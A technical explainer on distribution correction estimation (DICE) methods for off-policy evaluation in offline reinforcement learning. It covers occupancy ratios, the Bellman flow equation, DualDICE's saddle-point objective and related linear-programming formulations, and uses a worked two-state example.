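# Stationary distribution correction estimation in offline reinforcement learning

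## Fixed datasets, occupancy measures and the weights that link them

Offline reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that evaluates and improves decision-making rules using only a fixed set of past records. A hospital or an online shop may have years of logged decisions but hesitate to test a new rule on patients or customers, because even a trial costs money and can do harm. The records come from the rules in force at the time, so they contain many of the situations those rules led to, but perhaps very few of those a new rule would lead to.

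Stationary distribution correction estimation deals with this mismatch by weighting the records. Each recorded pair of situation and action gets a weight, which is above one if the pair would occur more often under the new rule than in the records, and below one if it would occur less often. With the right weights, averages over the records equal the averages that the new rule would have produced. Researchers call these methods DICE, for distribution correction estimation, a name that goes back to the method that *DualDICE* (Nachum, Chow and colleagues, 2019) introduced.

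### The decision process and the data

The usual model is the Markov decision process. At each step an agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and lands in a next state s′. The first state comes from a starting distribution p₀(s), and each later one from transition probabilities T(s′|s,a). "Markov" means that the next state depends on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the value of a policy is its expected discounted reward:

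ρ(π) = (1−γ) E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The factor (1−γ) puts the value on the scale of a single reward, so a policy that receives reward 1 at every step has value 1. Some papers omit the factor, which only multiplies every value by the constant 1/(1−γ).

The dataset D is a fixed collection of transitions (s, a, r, s′), and d^D(s,a) is the share of them that start from the pair (s,a). The transitions may come from one policy, several policies, or people whose policies are unknown. Off-policy evaluation estimates ρ(π) for a target policy π from such data. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, an overview of the theory, compare it with testing an image classifier. The classifier's error rate on held-out images is a simple average, and a standard inequality bounds its distance from the true error rate. No such simple average is available for a new policy,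 because the data contain the results of actions that other policies chose.

A two-state example is small enough to check every formula by hand. The states are A and B, and the actions are *stay* and *move*, which do what their names suggest, without any chance involved. Every run starts in A. The discount is γ = 0.5, and the reward is 1 for a step spent in B and 0 for a step spent in A. The target policy moves at A and stays at B, so it earns 0 at the first step and 1 at every later one, and its value is 0.5 × (0 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 0.5. In the order (A,stay), (A,move), (B,stay), (B,move), the data have shares

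d^D = (0.3, 0.1, 0.5, 0.1).

Averaging the recorded rewards gives 0.6, simply because 60% of the data sit in B. That is too high by a fifth.

### Weighting whole trajectories

The classical remedy is importance sampling. Suppose that one known policy π_D, the behaviour policy, produced the data, and that the records are whole trajectories of H steps. Under either policy, the probability of a trajectory is a product of the starting probability, the action probabilities and the transition probabilities. The environment is the same in both cases, so everything except the action probabilities cancels in the ratio:

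W = [π(a₀|s₀)/π_D(a₀|s₀)] × [π(a₁|s₁)/π_D(a₁|s₁)] × … (H factors)

The average over trajectories of discounted reward multiplied by the trajectory's weight W is an unbiased estimate of the target policy's value. The only condition is that π_D gives nonzero probability to every action π might take. Computing the estimate does not require the transition probabilities.

The trouble is the variance. Let u be the ratio at a single step. Its average under the data is always 1, because π_D cancels when one sums π_D(a|s) × π(a|s)/π_D(a|s) over the actions. If the ratios at different steps are independent and have the same distribution, the average of a product is the product of the averages, and so

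E[W²] = (E[u²])^H, Var(W) = (E[u²])^H − 1.

E[u²] equals 1 plus the variance of u, so it exceeds 1 whenever the ratio varies. The variance of W therefore grows exponentially with H. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) give this calculation in their survey *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*. The calculation simplifies by assuming independence, but they note that well-mixing Markov chains also show exponential growth, at a rate that depends on the chain.

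Jiang and Xie give an example in which the variance is huge even though the problem is simple. There is one state with two actions, the data come from a fair coin flip between them, and the target policy always takes the first. Then u is 2 or 0 with equal probability, E[u²] = 2, and Var(W) = 2^H − 1. At twenty steps the variance is over a million, and only about one trajectory in a million has a nonzero weight. Yet a modest dataset contains enough information about both actions. Their general bound on the error of importance sampling also grows exponentially with H. If C is the largest one-step ratio and n is the number of trajectories, the bound is of order √(C^H/n), times the largest possible return and a factor for the confidence level. C^H stays small only when C exceeds 1 by at most about 1/H, which means that the target policy barely differs from the one that collected the data.

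Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, gave the problem its name. Two standard repairs help without curing it. One weights each reward only by the ratios up to that step, and the other divides by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of trajectories. Liu and colleagues worked out a case with an odd number of states on a ring, where the agent can step left or right. The behaviour policy steps right with probability p and the target policy with probability 1−p. After H steps,

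Var(W) = A^H − 1, where A = (p³ + (1−p)³) / (p(1−p)).

For p = 0.7, the base A is about 1.76, so the variance after twenty steps is roughly 83,000. Dividing by the sum of the weights does not remove the exponential term. But the two policies are mirror images, and in the long run each spends equal time at every state on the ring, so there is no mismatch between their state distributions to correct. All of the variance comes from comparing paths, even though the average reward depends only on how often each state and action occurs.

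The two-state example has the same feature. Its data shares are those of one long run under a policy that leaves A a quarter of the time and B a sixth of the time. The only path from A with non-zero weight moves to B at the first step and stays there. Its weight over H steps is 4 × 1.2^(H−1), and the variance is that number minus 1. For γ = 0.5, ten steps are enough because later steps contribute only a thousandth of the discounted total, and the variance is a tolerable 19.6. For γ = 0.99, it takes nearly 700 steps to leave out the same share of the discounted total, and the variance exceeds 10^54.

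### The occupancy measure and the occupancy ratio

The alternative is to weight visits instead of paths. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time that it spends at each state-action pair:

d^π(s,a) = (1−γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a under π)

These shares add up to 1. Liu and colleagues describe an equivalent process in which an agent follows π but, after each step, restarts from a freshly drawn starting state with probability 1−γ. The occupancy measure is the long-run share of time this agent spends at each pair, which is why researchers also call it the discounted stationary distribution.

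With this definition the value turns into an ordinary average. Writing r(s,a) for the expected reward at a pair,

ρ(π) = (1−γ) Σ_t γ^t Σ_(s,a) Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a) r(s,a) = Σ_(s,a) d^π(s,a) r(s,a).

Multiplying and dividing by d^D inside the sum gives an average over the data:

ρ(π) = Σ_(s,a) d^D(s,a) × [d^π(s,a)/d^D(s,a)] × r(s,a) = E_D[w(s,a)·r]

Every DICE method estimates the factor w = d^π/d^D, called the occupancy ratio or stationary distribution correction. This ratio exists only if the data contain every state-action pair that the target policy visits.

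In the example the target policy is at (A,move) at time 0 and at (B,stay) ever after. The first has occupancy (1−γ) × 1 = 0.5, and the second gets the remaining 0.5. Hence

d^π = (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) and w = (0, 5, 1, 0).

The weighted average reward is 0.1 × 5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5, which is the true value. The weights have a variance of 2 under the data. With γ = 0.99, they become (0, 0.1, 1.98, 0) and their variance falls to about 0.96, whereas the trajectory weights exceeded 10^54 in the same case.

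The definition of w does not involve rewards. Van der Laan and Kallus (2026) point out in *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that one estimate of the weights can therefore evaluate the same policy under several rewards, while a method that estimates values would have to start again for each. "Marginalized importance weighting" is another name for this approach.

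### The Bellman flow equation

The formula for ρ(π) is of no use until somebody knows w, and w involves d^π, which nobody has observed. What makes estimation possible is a balance condition on d^π. Take the term for t = 0 out of the sum that defines it. That term contributes the visits that begin at the pair. Every later visit is an arrival from some earlier pair, and shifting the time index by one turns those terms into γ times the occupancy measure pushed one step forward:

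d^π(s′,a′) = (1−γ) p₀(s′) π(a′|s′) + γ Σ_(s,a) d^π(s,a) T(s′|s,a) π(a′|s′)

This is the Bellman flow equation, which some papers call the adjoint Bellman equation. An analogy is water in a network of pipes, where the amount at each junction equals what enters from outside plus what flows in from other junctions. The flow equation relates each state to the states that come before it, whereas the Bellman equation for values expresses a state's value through the states that come after.

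When γ is below 1, the equation has exactly one solution. Suppose there were two, and let δ be their difference. The starting term cancels, so δ equals γ times δ pushed one step forward. Pushing δ forward cannot increase the total of |δ|, so that total is at most γ times itself and must be zero.

To use the equation with data, take any function g of a state-action pair, multiply both sides by g(s′,a′) and add up over all pairs. This gives

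E_π[g(s,a)] = (1−γ) E[g(s₀,a₀)] + γ E_π[g(s′,a′)],

where E_π averages over pairs from d^π, s′ is the state that follows (s,a), and the target policy supplies both a₀ and a′. Replacing each average over d^π by a weighted average over the data and rearranging, one gets the form on which the whole family of methods depends:

E_D[w(s,a)(g(s,a) − γg(s′,a′))] = (1−γ) E[g(s₀,a₀)] for every function g.

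The converse also holds. If g is 1 at a single pair and 0 elsewhere, the statement reduces to the flow equation at that pair. So if a function ζ passes the test for every g, then ζ·d^D solves the flow equation, and by uniqueness ζ equals w wherever there are data. The test can therefore identify the right weights without data collected by running the target policy.

If g is 1 everywhere, the identity reduces to E_D[w] = 1, so correct weights always average to one. If g is the target policy's action-value function Q(s,a), the expected discounted reward from the pair onward, then Q(s,a) minus the expected γQ(s′,a′) is the reward at (s,a). The left side becomes E_D[w·r] and the right side becomes (1−γ)E[Q(s₀,a₀)]. Both equal ρ(π), and most evaluation methods estimate it from one or the other.

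On the running example, the flow equation at (A,move) requires 0.5 = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0, because every run starts there and the target policy never comes back to A. At (B,stay) it requires 0.5 = 0 + 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5), because both (A,move) and (B,stay) lead to B. The other two pairs have no visits on either side. For the test-function form, only two pairs have a non-zero weight, and the left side is

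0.1 × 5 × (g(A,move) − 0.5 g(B,stay)) + 0.5 × 1 × (g(B,stay) − 0.5 g(B,stay)).

The terms in g(B,stay) are −0.25 and +0.25 and cancel. What remains is 0.5 g(A,move), which is exactly (1−γ)E[g(s₀,a₀)], whatever g may be.

### Paths, visits and actions

Three different ratios go by the name of importance weight, and it is easy to mix them up. The trajectory ratio W compares the probabilities of whole paths. The occupancy ratio w compares shares of time at a pair. The policy correction π(a|s)/π_D(a|s) compares only the chances of an action once the agent is in a given state, and ignores how often each policy gets to that state. If a single policy π_D supplied the data, w is the policy correction multiplied by a ratio of state frequencies:

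| Pair | Data share d^D | Policy correction | State ratio | Occupancy ratio w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A,stay) | 0.3 | 0 | 1.25 | 0 |
| (A,move) | 0.1 | 4 | 1.25 | 5 |
| (B,stay) | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.83 | 1 |
| (B,move) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |

Weighting the data by the policy correction alone gives an estimate of 0.5 × 1.2 × 1 = 0.6, no better than the raw average. The correction fixes the mix of actions within each state but leaves the share of time in B at 60%, when it would be 50% under the target policy. With these weights, the flow equation fails for some test functions but not all. It holds for a constant g because the policy corrections average to one here. With g equal to 1 at (A,move) and 0 elsewhere, the left side is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 when it should be 0.5. Jiang and Xie make a related point about algorithms that keep the new policy's action probabilities close to the old ones. This limit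 restrains the product over a trajectory, but the product can still become exponentially large.

The occupancy ratio and the trajectory ratio are related. Among the behaviour policy's trajectories that pass through a given state-action pair at step t, the average weight up to that step equals the ratio of the two policies' probabilities of being at that pair then. Averaging keeps the expected value and reduces variance, and Liu and colleagues present their estimator as a further step in this direction. The gain is largest when many different histories pass through the same state, which is where the Markov assumption is most useful.

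The advantage of occupancy ratios over trajectory weights can also disappear. Jiang and Xie describe a tree-shaped process in which every sequence of actions ends in a different state. For any dataset, some policy has an occupancy ratio that is exponentially large in the depth of the tree. A similar problem arises if the agent cannot observe the full state and we treat the entire history as the state. Different histories never merge, so the occupancy ratio is again a product over time. Trajectory weighting still applies unchanged in that setting, because it uses states only through the action probabilities.

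### Estimating a ratio with only one of the two samples

Statistics has well-established methods for estimating the ratio of two distributions. Chen and colleagues list several, including KLIEP, which fits the ratio by minimising a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are), and LSIF, which fits it by least squares. One can also train a classifier to tell the two samples apart and compute the ratio from its predicted odds. All of these methods need a sample from each distribution, but as Liu and colleagues observed, the available data include a sample from d^D and none from d^π. The only direct way to sample from d^π is to run the target policy, which offline evaluation is meant to avoid.

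Least squares shows where the gap lies. The squared error of a candidate ζ is

E_D[(ζ − w)²] = E_D[ζ²] − 2E_π[ζ] + a constant,

since weighting the data by w turns an average over D into one over d^π. The first term is easy to compute from the records. The second calls for visits by the target policy. What the analyst does have is a set of transitions and some starting states, and the flow equation connects exactly these to d^π. DualDICE uses it to rewrite the missing term as an average over starting states.

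Liu and colleagues had found another way a year earlier. They estimated the ratio of state frequencies, here called ω(s), and multiplied it by the policy correction to get the full weight. Their condition for discounted rewards is that the quantity

L(ω,f) = γ E[(ω(s)·π(a|s)/π_D(a|s) − ω(s′)) f(s′)] + (1−γ) E[(1 − ω(s₀)) f(s₀)]

should be zero for every function f of the state, where the first average runs over recorded transitions and the second over starting states. Without f, the condition would concern the average over all the state-action pairs that led to one particular s′. In a large state space the data rarely contain two different pairs with the same successor, so there is nothing to average. The test function f pools information across successors instead. Training becomes a contest: one function ω tries to make L² small while another, f, tries to make it large. An opponent of this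 sort is what later papers call a critic. If f ranges over the unit ball of a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a class of smooth functions that a similarity measure between states defines, the best f has a closed formula and the contest reduces to an ordinary minimisation.

They also showed that if the weights average to one, the error in the estimated reward equals L evaluated at the target policy's value function. So the estimate is good whenever the critic's class contains that function and L is close to zero for every function in the class, even if the weights don't match the true ratio everywhere.

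The experiments covered a taxi moving on a five-by-five grid with 2,000 states, a pendulum with continuous states and actions, and traffic lights in the simulator SUMO. On the taxi task with undiscounted average reward, the method came close to an oracle that averages rewards from the target policy's own runs. As trajectories grew longer, ordinary importance sampling got worse and the new method got better, as expected from the variance calculation. The test conditions were favourable in some respects. On the taxi task, the target policy had 1,000 rounds of training, and the behaviour policies were mixtures of it with a version from round 950, so they were similar to it. The experimenters also knew every action probability because they had built the behaviour policies themselves.

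That last condition is the method's main limitation in practice. The formula for L contains π_D(a|s) for each recorded action. Nachum and colleagues object that real logs often come from several policies, that the logs may omit those policies' action probabilities, and that some of the policies may have depended on the history as well as the state, which makes the probabilities hard to reconstruct. The ratio π/π_D can also be very large at individual steps, which makes the training signal noisy.

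The proof for discounted rewards also assumes that the data follow the behaviour policy's own discounted occupancy. The algorithm meets this condition by sampling step t of a trajectory with probability proportional to γ^(t+1), so it requires the time step of each transition. The running example's shares come from a long undiscounted run, and the true state ratio fails the test there because L is −0.375 when f is 1 at A and 0 at B.

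Both requirements go away if the weights are functions of the pair (s,a) and not of the state alone. Liu and colleagues' condition uses an action drawn from π_D in place of one drawn from π, so it needs the ratio π/π_D to correct for the difference. In the flow equation for pairs, the recorded action is part of the argument of w. The only new action is a′, which the analyst can draw from the target policy because its probabilities are known. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) therefore uses samples of recorded pairs with their one-step successors under the target policy, and does not require the behaviour policy. The identity holds for any d^D that includes the pairs the target policy visits.

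## How DualDICE learns the weights

DualDICE estimates the occupancy ratio by least squares, without data collected by the target policy. A change of variables turns the term that would need such data into an average over starting states. A second function then removes the bias caused by having only one next state for each recorded transition. Nachum and colleagues put "Dual" in the method's name because both steps use convex duality.

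### From a single number to a function

Take two numbers m > 0 and n ≥ 0 and look for the x that minimises

½mx² − nx.

The derivative is mx − n, so the minimum is at x = n/m. The answer is a ratio, although the problem contains no division. Now give every state-action pair its own x, set m = d^D(s,a) and n = d^π(s,a), and add up the separate problems:

J₁(x) = ½ E_D[x(s,a)²] − E_π[x(s,a)]

Each state-action pair's term depends only on the value of x at that pair, so we can minimize the sum one pair at a time, which gives x = d^π/d^D = w. J₁ equals half the squared error from the previous section, up to a constant, and only estimating its second term requires visits by the target policy.

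### The change of variables

Let B^π be the Bellman operator for a reward of zero. It takes a function ν of state-action pairs and returns its discounted average one step later,

(B^πν)(s,a) = γ E[ν(s′,a′)],

where s′ follows (s,a) in the environment and a′ comes from the target policy. DualDICE writes x as the difference between ν and this average, which is the Bellman residual of ν:

x(s,a) = ν(s,a) − γ E[ν(s′,a′)]

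For every bounded x, exactly one bounded ν satisfies the equation. Its value at (s,a) is the expected discounted sum of x along the target policy's path from (s,a), and its magnitude is at most the largest |x| divided by 1−γ. Searching over all bounded ν is therefore equivalent to searching over all bounded x.

The gain appears in the second term of J₁. Write the average over d^π as a sum over time steps, with ν_t short for the expected value of ν(s_t,a_t) under the target policy:

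E_π[x] = (1−γ) Σ_t γ^t (ν_t − γν_(t+1))
= (1−γ) [(ν₀ − γν₁) + (γν₁ − γ²ν₂) + (γ²ν₂ − γ³ν₃) + …]
= (1−γ) ν₀

Each term cancels against the next, and what is left over after t steps shrinks to zero because ν is bounded and γ is below 1. Only the starting states remain. This is the flow equation again, with ν as the test function. The objective becomes

J(ν) = ½ E_D[(ν − B^πν)²] − (1−γ) E[ν(s₀,a₀)],

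and the Bellman residuals of its minimiser ν* are the occupancy ratios: ν* − B^πν* = w. The first term alone would have the useless solution ν = 0. The second term rewards high values of ν at the start, and the best compromise leaves a positive residual wherever the target policy goes.

The derivation fails for undiscounted problems (γ = 1), because adding a constant to ν does not change any residual and the sum that defines ν may not converge. *GenDICE* (2020) cites this restriction as a reason for using a different derivation.

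In the two-state example, every run starts in A and the target policy moves there, so the only starting pair is (A,move). Write ν₁ to ν₄ for the values at (A,stay), (A,move), (B,stay) and (B,move). After (A,stay) or (B,move) the agent is in A and the policy moves. After (A,move) or (B,stay) it is in B and the policy stays. With γ = 0.5 the objective is

½ [0.3(ν₁ − ½ν₂)² + 0.1(ν₂ − ½ν₃)² + 0.5(ν₃ − ½ν₃)² + 0.1(ν₄ − ½ν₂)²] − ½ν₂.

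ν₁ and ν₄ each occur in a single square, so the best choice is ν₁ = ν₄ = ½ν₂, which makes both squares zero. Setting the derivative for ν₂ to zero then gives 0.1(ν₂ − ½ν₃) = 0.5, so the residual at (A,move) is 5. The derivative for ν₃ gives 0.125ν₃ = 0.05 × 5, hence ν₃ = 2 and ν₂ = 5 + 1 = 6. The solution is

ν = (3, 6, 2, 3), with Bellman residuals (0, 5, 1, 0).

These residuals are the true weights from the previous section. The objective at this point is ½(0.1 × 25 + 0.5 × 1) − 0.5 × 6 = −1.5. In general the minimum is −½E_D[w²], because E_π[w] = E_D[w²].

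### The double-sampling problem

The example is easy partly because nothing in it is random. In a random environment, (ν − B^πν)² is the square of an average over possible next states, and each record contains only one of them. Squaring the sampled residual ν(s,a) − γν(s′,a′) instead gives an estimate that is too large on average, because the average of a square exceeds the square of the average by the variance. If one can average exactly over the policy's next action, the excess at each state-action pair is γ² times the variance of ν's next-state value. Kang and Jang (2025), in *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization*, give the same expression for methods that learn value functions by minimising Bellman residuals.

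The gradient has the same defect. Differentiating the squared residual produces a product of two averages over the next state, one from the residual and one from its derivative. Using the same s′ in both estimates the average of the product instead. Zhu and Ying (2019) note in *Borrowing From the Future* that an unbiased gradient step requires two independent samples of the next state, while the data supply only one. This is the double-sampling problem. A simulator could return to (s,a) and draw again, but this is impossible with a patient's medical record, and *Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that most systems without a simulator cannot be returned to the previous step.

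A small change to the example shows the size of this effect. Suppose *move* at A now fails half the time and leaves the agent in A, while the data shares stay the same. The target policy then spends two thirds of its discounted time in A. The true weights are 6.67 at (A,move) and 0.67 at (B,stay), and the policy's value is one third. Minimising the objective with sampled squares gives weights of 6.08 and 0.78, and an estimated value of 0.39. The error remains even with unlimited data, because the extra variance term penalises any ν that differs between A and B, so the solution makes this difference too small.

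*Full Gradient DQN Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the problem disappears in deterministic systems, because there is no average over next states to take. In stochastic systems, many works accept the bias and treat the one recorded next state as if it were the whole distribution, as Nachum and Dai observe in *Reinforcement Learning via Fenchel-Rockafellar Duality* (2020). Yang, Nachum and colleagues, in *Off-Policy Evaluation via the Regularized Lagrangian* (2020), consider this reasonable when the actions are discrete and the environment has little randomness. Zhu and Ying instead construct a substitute for the second sample from the following step of the same trajectory. Their method works when the transition probabilities vary slowly from state to state, but unlike DualDICE, it needs consecutive transitions.

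### The saddle-point objective

DualDICE removes the square itself. The Fenchel conjugate of ½x² is ½ζ², and writing the square as a maximum gives

½x² = max over ζ of (xζ − ½ζ²).

The maximum is at ζ = x. Inside the maximum, x occurs only to the first power. Applying this at every pair, with a separate ζ(s,a) for each, turns the objective into

J(ν,ζ) = E_D[(ν(s,a) − γν(s′,a′)) ζ(s,a) − ½ζ(s,a)²] − (1−γ) E[ν(s₀,a₀)],

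to minimise over ν and maximise over ζ. The step that moves the maximum outside the average is the interchangeability principle. It holds because a function ζ can take the best value at each pair independently of the others. The sampled value ν(s′,a′) now enters linearly, so one successor per record gives an unbiased estimate of the objective and of both gradients.

The device predates DualDICE. *Learning from Conditional Distributions via Dual Embeddings* (2016) uses it to handle conditional averages inside a convex loss, and Dai, Shaw and colleagues (2017), in *SBEED*, apply it to learning an optimal policy. They also rewrite their objective to show the correction explicitly, as the biased sampled square minus a second square that estimates the excess variance and so cancels it.

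For a fixed ν, the best ζ is the Bellman residual of ν. At the solution, ζ* = ν* − B^πν* = w, so ζ* gives the weights directly. Computing the residual from ν* instead would again require averaging over next states at each state-action pair.

For a fixed ζ, the terms in ν are

E_D[ζ(s,a)(ν(s,a) − γν(s′,a′))] − (1−γ) E[ν(s₀,a₀)],

which is the violation of the flow equation by ζ when the test function is ν. So ν is the critic in this method. If ζ violates the equation anywhere, some ν makes the expression negative, and multiplying that ν by a large constant lowers the objective without limit. Only weights that satisfy the flow equation survive this test.

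If the contest in the example starts with every weight at one, as in a plain average of the records, the derivative of the objective with respect to ν(A,move) is that pair's weighted share of the data, 0.1, minus the share that the flow equation requires. The required share is 0.5 for visits that begin at (A,move) plus 0.5 × 0.4 for visits that arrive from (A,stay) and (B,move), or 0.7 in total. The derivative is therefore −0.6, so a descent step raises ν(A,move). This increases the residual at (A,move), and the ascent step for ζ then raises the weight there towards 5. The increase in ν(A,move) also reduces the residuals at (A,stay) and (B,move), the two pairs that lead to (A,move), so their weights fall towards zero.

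DualDICE removes the bias exactly only if the function class for ζ contains the residual of ν. Otherwise, the inner maximum is smaller than the true squared term by half the mean squared distance between the residual and the closest function in the class. Kang and Jang derive the corresponding gap for value learning. The bias also returns if the class is too flexible. In a continuous state space, no two records may share a state-action pair, so a ζ that can take any value at each record will match the sampled residual there, making the inner maximum equal to the sampled square. With finite data, the method works only if ζ is smooth enough to pool records from similar pairs.

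DualDICE's saddle-point formulation also has a computational drawback. *Borrowing From the Future* (2020), a follow-up to Zhu and Ying's paper of the same title, warns that a saddle-point problem can be much harder to solve than a direct minimisation. DualDICE's objective is favourable in that it is linear in the function ν and concave in the function ζ, but when neural networks represent these functions, it is no longer convex or concave in the network parameters.

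### Other convex functions, and the algorithm

The square is one choice among many. Replace the scalar problem by minimising m·f(x) − n·x for a convex, differentiable f. The derivative is zero where f′(x) = n/m. The same change of variables and the same use of the conjugate lead to

J(ν,ζ) = E_D[(ν(s,a) − γν(s′,a′)) ζ(s,a) − f*(ζ(s,a))] − (1−γ) E[ν(s₀,a₀)].

The optimal ν now satisfies f′(ν* − B^πν*) = w, so the residual ν* − B^πν* is no longer the weight itself. The optimal ζ* still equals w, because the best ζ for a given residual x is f′(x).

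Nachum and colleagues used f(x) = ⅔|x|^(3/2) in their control tasks. For this f, the conjugate is ⅓|ζ|³ and the residuals are the squares of the weights. In the two-state example, the residuals are (0, 25, 1, 0) and ν is (13, 26, 2, 13), while ζ remains (0, 5, 1, 0).

The only requirement on f is that f′ can take every value the weights may have. An exponential f meets this requirement just in part, because its derivative is always positive. No finite residual therefore gives a weight of exactly zero, which two of the four pairs in the example need.

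In practice ν and ζ are usually neural networks, and training alternates small steps on random batches:

```
Inputs: transitions, starting states, target policy π,
        conjugate f*, networks ν and ζ

Repeat for a fixed number of rounds:
    draw a batch of transitions (s, a, s′) and starting states s₀
    draw a′ from π(·|s′) and a₀ from π(·|s₀)
    J ← batch average of
          (ν(s,a) − γ ν(s′,a′)) ζ(s,a) − f*(ζ(s,a))
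          − (1−γ) ν(s₀,a₀)
    move the parameters of ν down the gradient of J
    move the parameters of ζ up the gradient of J

Return ζ
```

DualDICE estimates value by averaging ζ(s,a)·r over the dataset, and it uses rewards only in this last step. The gradient for ν is taken through both ν(s,a) and ν(s′,a′), since both appear in the flow equation. If the states and actions are few enough to list, no training loop is necessary. With f(x) = ½x², the objective is quadratic in ν, so one can average the recorded successors of each state-action pair and solve a system of linear equations.

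### Why ν is not the policy's value function

The function ν has the same inputs as an action-value function and obeys a Bellman equation, so it is tempting to read it as one. But the equation is ν = w + B^πν, in which the weight w stands where the reward should be. With the square as f, ν(s,a) is the discounted sum of occupancy ratios that the target policy would collect from (s,a) onward. The two functions look quite different in the example:

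| Pair | Data share | Weight w | ν | Action value Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A,stay) | 0.3 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 |
| (A,move) | 0.1 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| (B,stay) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| (B,move) | 0.1 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

In state B, *stay* earns more than *move*, but ν is higher for *move* because moving leads back to A, where the target policy takes an action that is rare in the data. A large ν indicates that the target policy will tend to reach state-action pairs with large ratios, whose rewards may be high or low. Applying the usual formula for a policy's value to ν gives (1−γ)ν(A,move) = 3, which is E_D[w²], while the policy's actual value is 0.5.

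So ν changes with the dataset, even if the policy and the environment stay the same, but not with the rewards. Yang and colleagues derive the general formula for ν, with the opposite sign because they write the problem as a maximisation over the weights. Nachum and Dai see a practical advantage in leaving rewards out, because learning action values from single transitions tends to require several stabilising tricks.

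### What the derivation assumes

The first premise is coverage, which requires d^D to be positive wherever d^π is positive. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) states the same condition as absolute continuity of d^π with respect to d^D. Without coverage, the objective can have no minimum. In the scalar problem, this happens when m = 0 and n > 0, because the objective is then −nx. Similarly, if the two-state data contained no record of (A,move), ν(A,move) could grow indefinitely, with ν(A,stay) and ν(B,move) at half its value to keep their residuals at zero, and the objective would decrease without bound. A neural network or a limit on ν would stop the decrease, but the result would reflect that restriction and not the data. The data can safely omit pairs that the target policy never visits.

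Nachum and colleagues also assume that the ratio is bounded, w ≤ C for some finite C. If there are finitely many pairs, coverage already guarantees this, and in the example C can be 5. In continuous spaces it is a separate condition. For instance, if a single variable z between 0 and 1 has uniform data and a target density of 1/(2√z), the data cover the whole interval, but the ratio grows without limit near zero and E_D[w²] is infinite, so the objective again has no finite minimum. The survey *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* makes the general point that replacing trajectory weights with stationary ones removes the growth with the horizon but still requires a finite ratio.

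The third requirement is a sample of starting states from p₀. Logs of complete episodes contain one, but a collection of loose transitions may not. Arbitrary states from the dataset are not a valid substitute. In the example, 60% of the records begin in B, so using the recorded states as starting states would give weights that are correct for a policy that starts in B 60% of the time. The estimate would then be 0.8, while the value from A is 0.5.

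DualDICE also needs actions sampled from the target policy at each recorded next state and each starting state, but it doesn't need their probabilities. Sampling is easy if the target policy is a computer program. It can be hard if the policy is a clinical guideline that leaves room for judgement, or a rule that depends on history missing from the recorded state. The next action in the log can't be used instead, because it came from the old policy and the flow equation needs actions from the target policy.

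### The meaning of "behaviour-agnostic"

Nachum and colleagues call DualDICE agnostic to knowledge of the behaviour policy. Its objective contains no action probabilities from the policies that collected the data, so the requirements of Liu and colleagues' earlier method no longer apply. The data may come from any number of unknown policies, even ones that depended on the past. Yang and colleagues mention human decision-makers as a possible source.

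The behaviour policy still matters because the ratio has d^D in its denominator, so each dataset has its own correct weights. If the two-state data had come from the target policy, in proportion to its occupancy measure, the weights at both visited pairs would be 1 instead of 5 and 1. Data from policies very different from the target lead to larger ratios and usually to noisier estimates, and no method can make up for missing data on actions that the old policies never tried.

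DualDICE's estimates can also be wrong when the old decision-makers had information that the records lack. The derivation assumes that each recorded s′ comes from T(s′|s,a), the same transition probabilities that apply under the target policy. Suppose doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who looked unwell, but the records do not include how patients looked. The recorded outcomes after the drug are then worse than they would be if a new policy gave it to everyone with the same recorded state. DualDICE would treat those outcomes as the drug's normal effect, and the estimate would be wrong however large the dataset.

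## The shared Lagrangian and what each regulariser does

DualDICE's objective came from a change of variables, and later methods derived similar objectives in other ways. Yang and colleagues found that each objective is the Lagrangian of the same linear program, plus a few optional terms. Some of these options affect only training and leave the weights at the true ratio, while others bias the weights in a way that more data cannot correct.

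### Two linear programs with the same value

A linear program optimises a linear function under linear constraints. Policy evaluation can take this form with a value function as the unknown:

minimise (1−γ) E[ν(s₀,a₀)] subject to ν(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ν(s′,a′)] at every pair.

It can also take this form with an occupancy measure as the unknown:

maximise Σ_(s,a) d(s,a) r(s,a) subject to the Bellman flow equation for d at every pair.

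When γ is below 1, the action-value function Q is the only ν that satisfies the first set of constraints, and d^π is the only d that satisfies the flow equation. Both programs therefore have the value ρ(π), leaving nothing to optimise. The linear-programming form is still useful because the two programs are duals, so the unknowns of each are the multipliers on the constraints of the other.

*AlgaeDICE* (Nachum, Dai and colleagues, 2019) writes the value program with "at least" in place of "equal to". Any ν that satisfies this weaker constraint is at least Q everywhere, because repeatedly applying the constraint's right-hand side to ν can only lower it, and the limit is Q. The minimum is therefore still ρ(π), and a minimising ν still equals Q at every pair the target policy can reach. At other pairs, ν may exceed Q without affecting the objective. In the occupancy program, this change adds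 the constraint d ≥ 0.

The Lagrangian moves the constraints into the objective by multiplying each violation by its multiplier. Writing d as d^D·ζ turns the sum over pairs into an average over the data:

L(ν,ζ) = (1−γ) E[ν(s₀,a₀)] + E_D[ζ(s,a)(r + γν(s′,a′) − ν(s,a))],

to minimise over ν and maximise over ζ. Collecting the terms in ν gives the same quantity in another form:

L(ν,ζ) = E_D[ζ·r] + {(1−γ) E[ν(s₀,a₀)] − E_D[ζ(s,a)(ν(s,a) − γν(s′,a′))]}.

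The expression in braces tests the flow equation as in DualDICE, except that DualDICE's ν has the opposite sign. If the weights ζ violate the flow equation, some choice of ν makes this expression arbitrarily negative. The maximisation over ζ therefore has only one candidate, ζ = w, for which the expression is zero and L = ρ(π).

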